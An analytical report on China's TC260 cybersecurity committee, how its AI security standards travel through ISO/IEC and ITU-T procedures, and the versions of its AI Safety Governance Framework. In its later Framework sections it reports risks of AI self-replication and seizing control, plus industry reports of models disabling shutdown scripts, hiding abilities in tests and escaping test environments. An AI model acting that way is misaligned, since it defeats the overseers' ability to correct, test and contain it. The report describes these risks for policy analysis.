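# TC260 and the export of Chinese AI security standards to ISO/IEC and ITU-T

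## TC260, the international committees and how a proposal becomes a standard

TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is the Chinese national committee that writes standards on cybersecurity, data security and AI security. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that issues the country's national standards. Its AI standards cover, for example, how a company should handle a chatbot's training data or label AI-generated images. Since 2024, TC260 has published an account of AI risks in English and called for wider use of Chinese standards abroad. Over the same period, Chinese institutes and companies have brought proposals on generative AI to the joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and to ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication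 Union, a United Nations agency.

Judging how far TC260's own requirements reach international standards through these routes requires knowing which Chinese body is behind a given proposal and how other countries can change the text before it is published.

### Who runs TC260 and who may join

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, dates the committee to 15 April 2002 in its database entry *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, which still uses the committee's older name. According to SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows standardisation in China, three state bodies direct the committee: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; SAC; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

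CAC chairs TC260. CAC deputy director Wang Jingtao opened the committee's March 2026 meeting as chairman, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SACTC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). A CAC vice-minister also led the committee in its second term. The seven vice-chairmen of that term came from CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the State Secrecy Bureau and three other agencies, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from the American technology industry's office in Beijing. The secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under MIIT.

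CAC, the regulator that issues China's rules on generative AI, also chairs the committee that writes the supporting standards, and it can propose standards itself. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), for example, CAC has proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software), and the state-owned carrier China Mobile is leading the drafting.

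Chinese and foreign companies and institutes may join TC260. Its second committee had 81 members, up from 48 in the first, and USITO counted four foreign companies with full membership, which no foreign company had held before. Working groups under the committee draft the standards, and only their members may take part in drafting, according to rules that SESEC (2019) published in English. The organisation leading a project must call for participants within 30 days, hold a meeting at least every two months and circulate the text a week before each meeting. A participant whose delegates miss two meetings in a row is considered to have withdrawn.

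Foreign firms take part in TC260's work through their companies in China. The working group on AI security that TC260 launched in 2026 has 89 member organisations, including Microsoft (China), Dell (China), Siemens (China) and Amazon Web Services' company in Beijing. These firms can read and criticise a Chinese draft before any version of it goes abroad.

### What the documents bind anyone to

The prefix on a TC260 standard shows whether it is mandatory or recommended. Mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, from *guobiao* ("national standard"), and companies within their scope must comply. One example is GB 46864-2025, on wiping data from electronic products. Another, in force since September 2025, sets out how services must label AI-generated content; SESEC called it China's first mandatory AI standard while TC260 was still drafting it. Recommended standards have the prefix GB/T,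 and companies may choose whether to follow them. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists the data-wiping standard alongside GB/T standards.

TC260 also issues documents in its own name, without a national standard number. These include the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding account of AI risks and countermeasures, and technical documents such as TC260-003 (early 2024), on the security of generative AI services. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes technical documents as "quasi-standards" that give companies guidance until a national standard exists.

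Requirements can change considerably as a TC260 technical document becomes a national standard. Within three months of issuing TC260-003, TC260 published a draft national standard based on it. The technical document had required companies that built on someone else's foundation model to use one registered with the authorities. The draft dropped this requirement after complaints from industry and experts. Geopolitechs notes that the technical document also told providers to suspend any user who made three unlawful or harmful inputs in a row, or five in one day. The draft still required providers to act but let them set the thresholds. Anyone looking for a TC260 rule in an international text therefore has to specify which TC260 document they mean.

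The GB/T standard also has more force in China than the word "recommended" suggests. TC260 wrote the 2024 draft to support China's binding Interim Measures on generative AI services, and intended it as a reference for "relevant authorities" as well as for companies. A company that ignores the GB/T text still has to satisfy the regulator some other way. An international standard that borrowed the same clauses would not put companies outside China under that pressure.

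### One Chinese word, two English ones

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually means freedom from accidental harm, and in AI it has come to include freedom from harm caused by a system's own behaviour. Security means protection against an attacker. Translators of Chinese titles have to choose between the two words, and they choose differently. Writing about one standard, Geopolitechs used "safety" in its headline and "security" in the standard's title. SESEC once wrote "security/safety". TC260's own Framework has "Safety" in its English name, while TC260-003 is usually translated with "Security".

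The choice between the two English words matters because readers expect different things from them. An engineer who opens a document on security expects to read about attacks, access rights and stolen data. TC260's requirements cover those, but they also cover what users may type into a chatbot and what it may answer, which the label "security" barely suggests.

The word also affects which international committee receives a proposal, because the committees define their areas of work in English. Within JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, subcommittee SC 27 handles information security, cybersecurity and privacy, while SC 42 handles artificial intelligence. In ITU-T, Study Group 17 (SG17) handles security. An *anquan* text labelled "security" looks like work for SC 27 or SG17, while one labelled "safety" or "risk" looks more like work for SC 42. The label determines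 which foreign experts read the text first and can also determine which Chinese committee prepares it.

### Who speaks for China

ISO and IEC work through national bodies, and in their joint committees each country has one vote. China's national body is SAC. For each international committee, a national body relies on a domestic mirror committee that prepares the country's comments and votes.

For SC 27 that group is TC260. SC 27's own officers, Fumy and Humphreys (2018), call it the "Chinese SC 27 mirror committee" in *Letter of Appreciations and Press Relaase*, written after SC 27 met in Wuhan. That statement is eight years old, but the contact has continued. SESEC reported that more than 30 international experts from SC 27 and the related SC 44 attended TC260's standards week in Kunming in September 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1's profile of SC 27 (2026) lists the subcommittee's Chinese officers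 under SAC rather than TC260, as expected, since SAC is the member.

SC 42 has a different Chinese counterpart, SAC/TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national committee on information technology (TC28). SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) identifies the subcommittee as the mirror of SC 42 and places its secretariat in CESI. CESI therefore runs the secretariats of both Chinese committees, but their leadership differs. According to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026), TC28's chairman and three of its five vice-chairmen come from MIIT. The other two vice-chairmen come from the equipment department of the Central Military Commission and the state administration for the defence industry. None of the six comes from CAC.

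The AI subcommittee has more than 100 experts of its own registered in the international SC 42, where they lead five projects, including a technical specification on risks in generative AI. At home, the subcommittee mainly follows MIIT guidelines for the AI industry, whereas TC260 wrote its generative AI requirements to carry out a CAC regulation. A project that came up through SC 42 therefore started under a different ministry from TC260's requirements, although the two can agree.

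ITU-T's members are states, but companies, research institutes and universities can also join. MIIT represents the Chinese state, while state institutes and telecom firms submit papers under their own names. Less of this work is publicly documented than for ISO/IEC. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's list of its members' joint proposals to ITU-T's 2024 assembly (APT, 2024) gives one small sign of how the work is divided. China led the proposal on ITU-T's rules of procedure, and the contact person had a China Telecom address.

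A Chinese proposal does not always come from TC260. In SC 27 it is reasonable to assume that it does, because TC260 prepares China's position there. In SC 42 the link needs separate evidence, and in ITU-T the proposer may be a company with a product to sell. CESI's name on a draft is weak evidence, since CESI serves both committees. A drafter's nationality is also weak evidence, because the experts whom a country appoints to an ISO/IEC working group act in a personal capacity, at least formally. A clause that matches a TC260 document, or a proposal form that cites one, is better evidence.

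### The route through ISO/IEC

A single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives came into force on 5 October 2026, replacing, among other things, the separate supplement that JTC 1 had used. ISO (2026) told its members of the change in May, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) repeated the notice. Proposals from 2024 and 2025 began under the earlier rules, but any that are still open now follow the new ones.

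Under the new edition, ISO/IEC (2026), an idea can spend up to 24 months as a preliminary work item, which commits nobody to a standard. The process really starts with a new work item proposal (NP). This can come from a national body, an international committee or its secretariat, certain partner organisations, or the central management of ISO or IEC. Companies and national committees cannot submit one themselves, so TC260 has to go through SAC. The proposer fills in a form, nominates a project leader and supplies a first working draft or at least an outline. This gives the proposer an advantage, because everyone else then amends its text.

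The committee's chair and secretariat check the form against the committee's scope and existing work, and may add comments. The proposal then goes to a ballot of the P-members, the countries that have promised to participate actively and vote. O-members observe and may comment. To pass, the proposal needs yes votes from two-thirds of the P-members that vote, and enough of the countries voting yes must commit experts to the work. The minimum is five countries in committees with 17 or more P-members, including SC 27, which has 55.

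Suppose 30 of the 55 vote yes or no and the rest abstain. Twenty yes votes meet the first condition. If only four of those 20 countries name experts, the proposal still fails, although the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find a fifth. Eleven no votes with written justifications would block it outright. A no vote without a justification isn't counted.

Once a proposal is accepted, a working group revises the working draft until its experts reach consensus. The result goes to all members as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks of comments. Most of the bargaining over content happens at this stage. Members can ask the committee to delete a clause, turn a requirement into a recommendation or change the title. The committee has to respond to every comment but doesn't have to accept it. The chair judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as the absence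 of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. The leadership has to try to resolve any sustained opposition but may proceed if it can't. If the chair is in doubt about consensus, he or she can use a two-thirds vote to decide.

Widening a project is harder than trimming it, because two-thirds of the voting P-members must agree to expand the scope, while a working group can leave out a paragraph it cannot agree on.

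An International Standard then faces up to two more ballots, and a technical specification, a lighter format for subjects still in development, faces one:

| Ballot | Length | Who votes | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | P-members | Two-thirds in favour, plus experts from five countries (four in committees of up to 16 P-members) |
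| Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Final draft | 6 weeks | All national bodies | The same as for the enquiry draft |
| Draft technical specification | 8 weeks | P-members | Two-thirds in favour |

An enquiry draft can win more than two-thirds of the vote and still fail under the quarter rule. If 44 countries vote, all of them P-members, and 32 are in favour, the draft has 73 per cent support but fails because the 12 negative votes are more than a quarter of the total. A technical specification with the same result would pass. A proposer who expects resistance therefore has a reason to choose this lighter format, and a committee that cannot agree on a full standard may publish a technical specification instead.

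The enquiry draft is also the last text that members can change. If it passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the revised text becomes the final draft, on which members can only vote yes, vote no or abstain. Opponents can also use delay to stop a project, because one that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically. Only a project for an International Standard can get an extension, once, for up to a year.

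### The route through ITU-T

ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. An assembly of members meets every four years to set the topics, and study groups such as SG17 write the texts. The rules of procedure are in ITU's *Resolution 1 (Rev. Geneva, 2022)* (2022). ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* (2024) shows that this version remained in force after the 2024 assembly. The assembly postponed proposals to revise it, leaving them for study until 2028, according to its proceedings (ITU, 2024).

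An ITU-T project begins with a contribution, a paper in which a member proposes a new work item. The member attaches a form that describes the scope and the relation to existing Recommendations, and lists the supporting members "committing to contributing actively". One completed form published by ITU lists Canada, Cameroon, Korea, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. Other forms list companies or universities, so five supporters can come from fewer than five countries, whereas in ISO/IEC each must represent a different country.

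The study group decides by consensus at its meeting whether to start the work, with no postal ballot at this stage. A member that dislikes a proposal can object there, ask for a narrower scope or a new title, or suggest that the work belongs in another group.

ITU members have disputed for years how much support a new work item should need. The United Kingdom and the United States submitted papers on the handling of new items, and in June 2023 Germany, the Netherlands and Romania proposed a compromise on the level of support, according to an ITU working document. Another contribution to ITU opposes any added constraint, treating supporting members as "only a prerequisite" and leaving the decision to consensus at the meeting. The existing text on working methods, Recommendation A.1, dates from 2019. The RCC, the post-Soviet states' communications grouping, complained in its *Proposal to update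 Recommendation ITU-T A.1* (2024) that some of the provisions were open to interpretation. ITU's work programme listed a revision for 2026. Easier entry suits members with many companies and institutes to send, such as China.

Once the group has accepted a work item, an editor develops the text from members' contributions over several meetings. Approval then follows one of two tracks. Most technical texts take the alternative approval process (AAP), set out in ITU Recommendation A.8. The study group gives its "consent" to the text, and a last call for comments follows. If nobody raises a substantial point, the Recommendation is approved without another meeting. If comments remain unresolved, the text goes back for discussion.

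Texts with policy or regulatory implications take the traditional approval process (TAP). The study group "determines" that a text is mature, and ITU then formally consults the member states. As the procedure is usually described, 70 per cent of the states that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval, and no member state present at the meeting may object. Companies can speak during the drafting, but only member states decide at this last step. A single government can therefore block a proposal that entered easily with the support of a few firms, so members argue over which track a text should take.

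ISO/IEC standards and ITU-T Recommendations are binding only when a law or contract adopts them, and a country that voted against one can ignore it. However, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to use International Standards as a basis for their own technical rules where appropriate. ISO and IEC members may also republish a text as a national standard, even if their country sent nobody to the drafting.

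## What Chinese officials say they want and how TC260 has organised for it

### The declared aims

MIIT issued its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) in June 2024 with CAC, SAC and the state planning commission. The guidelines call for China to help draft at least 20 international AI standards and produce more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026.

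The target of taking part in 20 international standards is modest, because a country can take part in one by sending experts to comment on it. By mid-2025 China had experts in every working group of JTC 1, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). The target also covers the whole AI industry, from chips and speech recognition to farming. Safety and governance is one of seven branches in the guidelines, which don't divide the 20 standards among the branches, so China could meet the target without taking part in any safety or governance standards.

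SESEC reported that TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, opened the committee's standards week in Haikou in December 2024 with four priorities. The first three were domestic: protecting critical infrastructure, governing data and guiding new technologies such as AI. Under the fourth, China's influence abroad, TC260 was to "continue to promote the global adoption of Chinese cybersecurity standards" and prepare to host SC 27 in 2025.

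Global adoption of standards written by China is a bigger ambition than taking part in ISO/IEC projects, where a country accepts that others will amend the text. Adoption could happen through an international committee, or a foreign government could use a GB/T standard directly. In SESEC's summary, Wang did not say which he had in mind. He also mentioned AI under the third priority, where his example was the labelling standard for use in China. The speech therefore doesn't show that TC260 already planned to take its generative AI requirements abroad.

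A month later TC260 published a draft plan for its AI standards, the AI Security Standards System, and took comments until 21 February 2025. The committee presented it as a response to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced in 2023, and as a way to carry out the AI Safety Governance Framework. An annex matches standards to the Framework's three kinds of risk inside the technology (models and algorithms, data, systems) and four in its use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). By then TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three implementation guidelines, according to SESEC (2025). It was working on eight more documents, one of them mandatory.

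The plan gives TC260 a list from which it could pick standards to export. The plan's main international link is the diplomatic initiative it cites, and SESEC's summary of the plan lists no international target.

MIIT did set a numerical target for 2025, though it covered every industry the ministry supervises. In *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点* (2025), its yearly plan for standards work, the ministry promised to support more than 100 international standards led by Chinese companies and institutions. It also wanted 88 per cent of international standards converted into Chinese ones.

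In April 2025 Wang returned to the subject in Suzhou, where TC260 also held a preparatory meeting for SC 27's visit. SESEC reported that he asked the committee to promote China's vision of cyberspace governance as a global consensus and to contribute to international rules. TC260 could pursue this political aim without getting any technical clauses adopted.

These statements are good evidence of what TC260's leadership wants. Wang raised the international aim at two consecutive standards weeks, in front of the people who draft the standards. Targets probably also affect behaviour, since an institute has a reason to propose international projects when its ministry counts them. But an official addressing a domestic audience has an incentive to make the ambition sound large, and a call for "global adoption" doesn't specify a clause, committee or country. Comparing the texts is the only way to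 establish whether a TC260 requirement got into an international draft, and ballots and comments are the evidence for whether other countries wanted it there.

### Study Group 1 and Working Group 9

TC260 created two groups at its standards week in Zhuhai, held from 31 March to 3 April 2026. One of them, Study Group 1, deals with international cybersecurity standards. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists its three tasks: following developments abroad, comparing domestic standards with international ones, and supporting Chinese proposals for international standards. Lin Ning, a senior standards expert at CESI, chairs the group.

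The comparison helps in preparing a proposal, because a text that repeats a published international standard is easy to turn down. Before proposing a Chinese standard on training data, for example, someone has to find out which of its clauses SC 27 or SC 42 already covers. The comparison is just as useful for bringing international standards into China, so the group's existence doesn't by itself show that exporting standards is the priority.

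Study Group 1 did not yet exist when Chinese institutes and firms made their proposals in 2024 and 2025, so it cannot have organised them.

Working Group 9 is the larger of the two initiatives, and its work is mostly domestic. It surveys AI security standards, proposes a framework for them and drafts new ones. TC260 had seven working groups when it met in September 2025, none of them for AI alone. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds large models, chairs the new group.

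At its first meeting the group discussed eight proposals for 2026, five standards already under way and two translation projects. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) includes titles on the government's use of large models, AI services that write code, safe training data, the detection of AI-generated content and the use of AI by minors. Two of the projects are mandatory standards. One covers chatbots that imitate human companions and supports a CAC regulation from April 2026. The group's leaders expect this standard to be approved in April 2027. The other covers AI agents. Some participants objected that nobody has clearly defined an agent and that binding rules could come too early. A foreign committee could raise the same objections if TC260 submitted the text there.

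The Zhuhai programme also included a talk on trends in international standardisation by Li Tieyan, Huawei's chief AI security expert. Li is vice-chair of the committee on securing AI at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

Chinese experts hold several posts in SC 27, but they do not convene any of the working groups that develop its standards. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of officers for August 2026, Chen Kai is convenor of the advisory group on strategy and Qiu Qin of the one on operations. The five working groups have convenors from Britain, Japan, Spain, Canada and Germany. Two Chinese experts belong to convenors' support teams. A strategy group can influence which subjects SC 27 takes up next, but a new project still has to win the ballot.

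### Hosting the committees

In 2024 Wang told TC260 to prepare for SC 27's visit, which he treated as part of China's influence in cybersecurity. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Important points from Working group and plenary meetings of JTC 1/SC 27* includes a schedule from late 2024 that tentatively placed the plenary and all the working group meetings in Kunming in autumn 2025.

At least part of SC 27 did meet in Kunming. The decisions of its Working Group 3, which deals with security testing, show that it met there from 8 to 12 September 2025 and thanked TC260 as host. The plenary very probably followed. At SC 27's previous meeting, in Virginia, the plenary was scheduled for the Monday and Tuesday after the working groups' week, which in Kunming would have been 15 and 16 September. TC260 opened its own standards week in Kunming on Sunday 14 September, and SC 27's chairman, Andreas Wolf,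 was among the speakers.

SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* lists the speakers and then the topics, apparently in the same order. On that reading, Wolf spoke about the state of SC 27 and the direction of its work, TC260's secretary-general, Yang Xudong, presented Chinese practice, and Jan Schallaböck, who chairs the subcommittee on privacy and consumer protection (SC 44), discussed privacy design. A panel discussed AI security. Wolf's presence shows that SC 27's leadership was willing to appear at a TC260 event, but not that he supported any Chinese proposal.

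The timing let TC260 show its work to foreign experts who were probably in town anyway, alongside more than 900 Chinese participants. Hosting makes it cheaper for a country to send many experts to the drafting sessions and gives proposers time to talk to sceptics outside them, but the host still has only one vote.

Working Group 3's decisions in Kunming look like ordinary committee business. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025), all the decisions were unanimous, and the group recommended editors for seven projects. Chinese experts were to lead two, a report on reusing security evaluations and the revision of a standard on testing cryptographic algorithms. The one project on AI, about rating attacks on deep learning, went to a Japanese editor with co-editors from Japan, the United States, South Korea and China.

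China had also hosted SC 27 well before the current campaign. Yang Xiaowei, then chairman of TC260, gave an opening speech at the 2018 meeting in Wuhan, and more than 680 people attended a forum held alongside it. Fumy and Humphreys noted that China used the meeting to propose new work, including on data security. The Kunming meeting continued this practice, with AI added to the programme.

The next large meeting had much less to do with TC260. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 27 and SC 42, held its plenary in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, led a Chinese delegation of 29 among more than 100 delegates. The results the Chinese side listed afterwards, in SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, were mainly about smart cities, unmanned systems and neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain). They included no AI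 security standard, and the closest item was the appointment of a Chinese expert as JTC 1's liaison to SC 27's working group on security controls.

TC28 is China's national committee for JTC 1 and covers all of its work except SC 27 and one other subcommittee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists the chairs and managers of SC 42 among those present at the Chengdu meeting, but not those of SC 27. The meeting is evidence of a broad Chinese effort in information technology standards, in which CESI has a large part, and should not be credited to TC260.

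ITU-T's SG17 met in Chongqing from 7 to 11 September 2026 for what it calls a content week, a round of drafting sessions between its full meetings. The plan in ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) gave Question 16, the AI security group, three days to advance texts due for completion at the next full meeting. SG17's working parties also met that week. They can move a text towards approval between full meetings, as one did in April. Members submitted 137 contributions according to ITU (2026), including a set of revisions from the United Kingdom and India, so China was not the only contributor.

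Two workshops opened the week. The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute issued the invitation to the morning workshop, which ITU's *Security of Intelligent Transport System and Connected Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) describes. The afternoon workshop dealt with attacks on AI agents. Its master of ceremonies, Liang Wei, is a vice-chair of SG17 and a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. Liang's CAICT colleague Naying Hu is an associate rapporteur of Question 16 and helps run its sessions. MIIT and its institutes were the visible organisers. The opening speakers in ITU's programme came from MIIT, the city's economic commission, SG17 and a state inspection company, and neither workshop had one from CAC or TC260.

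Chinese organisations also promote standards outside these committees. The World Digital Technology Academy, an international association, has issued security tests for large models that it drafted with Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. The academy can publish a test more quickly because it doesn't need a ballot of national members, but the test lacks the standing of an ISO/IEC standard in trade law. The World Internet Conference, which grew out of China's annual internet summit, also runs a standards programme. China Daily (2026) reported that ITU's standards bureau gave opening remarks at the conference's AI workshop in July 2026, and that a deputy secretary-general of the CyberSecurity Association of China spoke. These venues give Chinese firms a foreign audience, and a test published there may later serve as a draft for a formal committee. However, such texts are poor evidence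 of TC260's own reach unless they borrow from a TC260 document.

### The count of 78

On 24 November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI, the largest official figure for China's results. The count is not independent, because SAMR includes SAC, which submits China's proposals to ISO and IEC. Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's standards innovation department, said the total comprised 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Fifteen technical bodies had worked on the sector standards.

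Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) does not list the standards' titles or define "led". In ordinary committee usage, a country leads a project if it proposed it or supplied the main editor. TC260 used the term in August 2025 for ISO/IEC 27553-2, a standard on biometric login for mobile phones that had taken almost three years from start to publication, according to SESEC's *China Advances Cybersecurity with Several New Standards and Revisions*. An editor has real influence on the text because they prepare each draft and suggest how to answer comments. But the other countries still decide what stays in, so a Chinese-led standard can contain little that China first proposed.

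Official counts can also include projects that are far from finished. TC28's 2025 report, as summarised by SESEC, credited China with leading nine international standards on brain-computer interfaces, of which one was published, three were in development and five were still in preliminary research. If SAMR counts the same way, many of the 78 may not be published yet, and some will never become standards.

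The 78 can't be compared directly with the 2024 target of 20, because the target was for taking part by 2026, while the 78 are projects led, with no starting date. China may well have met the target easily, given how low it was, but some of the 78 could be older than the target.

SAMR did not say how many of the standards deal with security. It listed "security and trustworthiness" as one of the fields covered by the 29 foundational standards, along with data governance and human-computer interaction. Even if a third of the 29 dealt with security, that would be about ten standards, or one in eight of the total. Fewer probably overlap with TC260's requirements, because trustworthiness usually also includes subjects such as bias and explainability.

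SAMR singled out only one generative AI project, guidance on risks, which it called a world first. This appears to be the technical specification that Chinese experts lead in SC 42. If so, it is a project of TC28's AI subcommittee, not TC260.

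## Official English versions of the Framework and of national standards

SAMR's count of 78 covers projects in international committees. TC260 also publishes its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which it wrote partly for foreign readers. It has issued a new version every September since 2024, each in Chinese and English. TC260's national standards contain much more detailed requirements, but the known projects to translate those on AI security date only from 2026.

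### Whom TC260 addresses

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. SESEC reposted the English text with a note that TC260 had provided it, so the wording is the committee's own. In the opening paragraph, TC260 presents the Framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and hopes to promote consensus among "governments, international organizations, companies, research institutes, civil organizations, and individuals". The inclusion of international organisations suggests that TC260 did not intend the Framework as a purely domestic guideline.

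TC260 still had foreign readers in mind two years later. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by China National Radio's website 央广网, reports comments by Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0. He said that China cared about helping Global South countries build their AI capacity, and that its approach offered a practical reference for AI safety governance worldwide. This is a modest claim, since a government can consult a text without adopting any of it.

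The Framework is not binding, but a company in China would be unwise to ignore it. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). No regulator outside China uses it this way, so it matters there only if someone chooses to borrow from it.

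### Risks and countermeasures in version 1.0

In version 1.0 TC260 lists 26 risks. Half of them arise inside the technology and half from its use. The committee then proposes technical countermeasures for each of seven groups:

| Group | Risks listed | An example | A proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | 6 | Nobody can explain or trace an output | Make the system's reasoning and results easier to explain |
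| Data | 4 | An attacker tampers with training data | Use accurate, diverse data from lawful sources and filter out the rest |
| AI systems | 3 | A foreign government cuts off chips or software | Consider supply chain security when choosing components |
| Cyberspace | 5 | Generated content leaks private information | Put a safeguard on outputs that contain sensitive data |
| Real world | 3 | A non-expert gets help in making a weapon | Trace how customers end up using the system |
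| Cognition | 2 | Bots and fake news shape public opinion | Develop better tests for AI-generated content |
| Ethics | 3 | A system treats social groups unequally | Filter training data and check outputs for discrimination |

Engineers in any country would recognise most of the technical risks, such as false outputs, poisoned data and hidden backdoors. Other entries reflect the concerns of the Chinese state. TC260 says that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security", and its entry on cognitive warfare includes interference in other countries' internal affairs. In 2024 SESEC described the Framework as a neutral "toolbox" well suited to international adoption, which is fair for the technical entries but not for the political ones.

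The countermeasures are less thorough than the list of risks. TC260 warns, for example, that a future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. It classes this as an ethical risk, a category for which it offers only two countermeasures. One addresses discrimination, and the other calls for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Those controls might help if a system in one of these sectors misbehaved, but they wouldn't stop a system from copying itself elsewhere.

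Besides the technical measures, TC260 (2024) proposed rules for managing AI. Authorities would grade AI systems and test them according to risk. They would also register systems that were used in certain industries or whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", for which TC260 gave no figure. It also proposed digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, and labels on their output. The document ends with separate guidelines for model developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public.

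The missing threshold is typical of version 1.0 of the Framework, which mostly states aims and leaves the tests and limits to TC260's standards. An auditor therefore couldn't use it to decide whether a company had complied. When TC260 published the Framework, four of those standards were out for public comment, covering generative AI services, data annotation, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content.

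### What changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 published version 2.0 of the Framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version kept the general structure but added a category of derivative risks. These are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies.

Version 2.0 also adds a five-level scale for grading risks, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A model that summarises minutes for one office would presumably get a low grade, and the same model a much higher one if it helped to run a city's power supply. Companies still need a method for assigning the grades, and TC260 is writing a national standard to provide one. SESEC listed it among the drafts open for comment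 in spring 2026.

In version 2.0, TC260 also reorganised the guidelines to follow an AI system from development through to use, instead of addressing each kind of reader separately as in version 1.0. SESEC thought this would leave fewer gaps. The new structure is also closer to the way companies organise development.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article by Jiang (2025), presented version 2.0 to English readers. TC260 had attributed the update partly to the release of small but capable open-source models, which make it much easier to set up an AI system. These models also make misuse harder to prevent, because a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it. In version 3.0, TC260 states that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open-source model and that nobody can repair every copy.

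Version 2.0 uses "loss of control" for the risk that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from a model or from the documents that a system searches before it answers. It also uses the term for the risk that AI escapes human control. TC260 made preventing such an escape one of its governance principles and added an annex on trustworthy AI, which calls for ultimate human control.

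Some of this was less new than the article suggests. Jiang quotes warnings about AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, and about AI that upsets views on employment, childbirth and education. Version 1.0 already listed both as ethical risks, in similar words. The change was that TC260 gave them more prominence.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. CAC guided the work and its data and technology centre helped draft it, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the Xinhua news agency's website, 新华网. The English half of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) runs to about 80 pages, whereas in version 1.0 the last set of guidelines started on page 26.

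Much of the growth comes from AI agents. TC260 now treats them separately from other applications and lists four kinds of risk:

- someone steals an agent's identity, or the agent has more permissions than it needs
- the agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker redirects it
- a tool that the agent calls is faulty or malicious
- someone corrupts or steals the agent's stored memory

A separate annex, 14 pages long in English, also covers managing these risks. There are separate parts on robots and other AI with a physical body, and on AI-driven cyberattacks. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 mentions industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It doesn't name the models or their makers.

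TC260 has also made the opening more suitable for foreign readers. One aim of version 1.0 was to "safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests". In the corresponding paragraph of version 3.0, TC260 omits this clause and instead proposes to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The principle on when to act against a risk listed national security first in 2024. It now lists the rights of the public and the public interest before national security, and adds human survival at the end.

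The principle on international cooperation has become more specific. In 2024 TC260 spoke of sharing best practices and building open platforms. It now names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and calls for countries to align their technical standards. That fits the chairman's campaign for Chinese standards abroad, but alignment can also mean that China changes its own standards. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Jiang quotes, praised version 2.0 partly because its approach to labelling AI content matched the American and European ones. He also called it a "China solution", but a measure that already matches American and European practice is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

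### Where the Chinese and English differ

The Framework's Chinese title, 人工智能安全治理框架, contains *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. TC260 chose "Safety" for all three versions. Two days after the first release, a China Daily (2024) article that cited TC260 called it a framework on AI "security". When CAICT and its Chinese partners published a set of voluntary industry commitments in July 2025, they translated *anquan* in the title as "Security and Safety". *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reproduces the commitments in Chinese and English.

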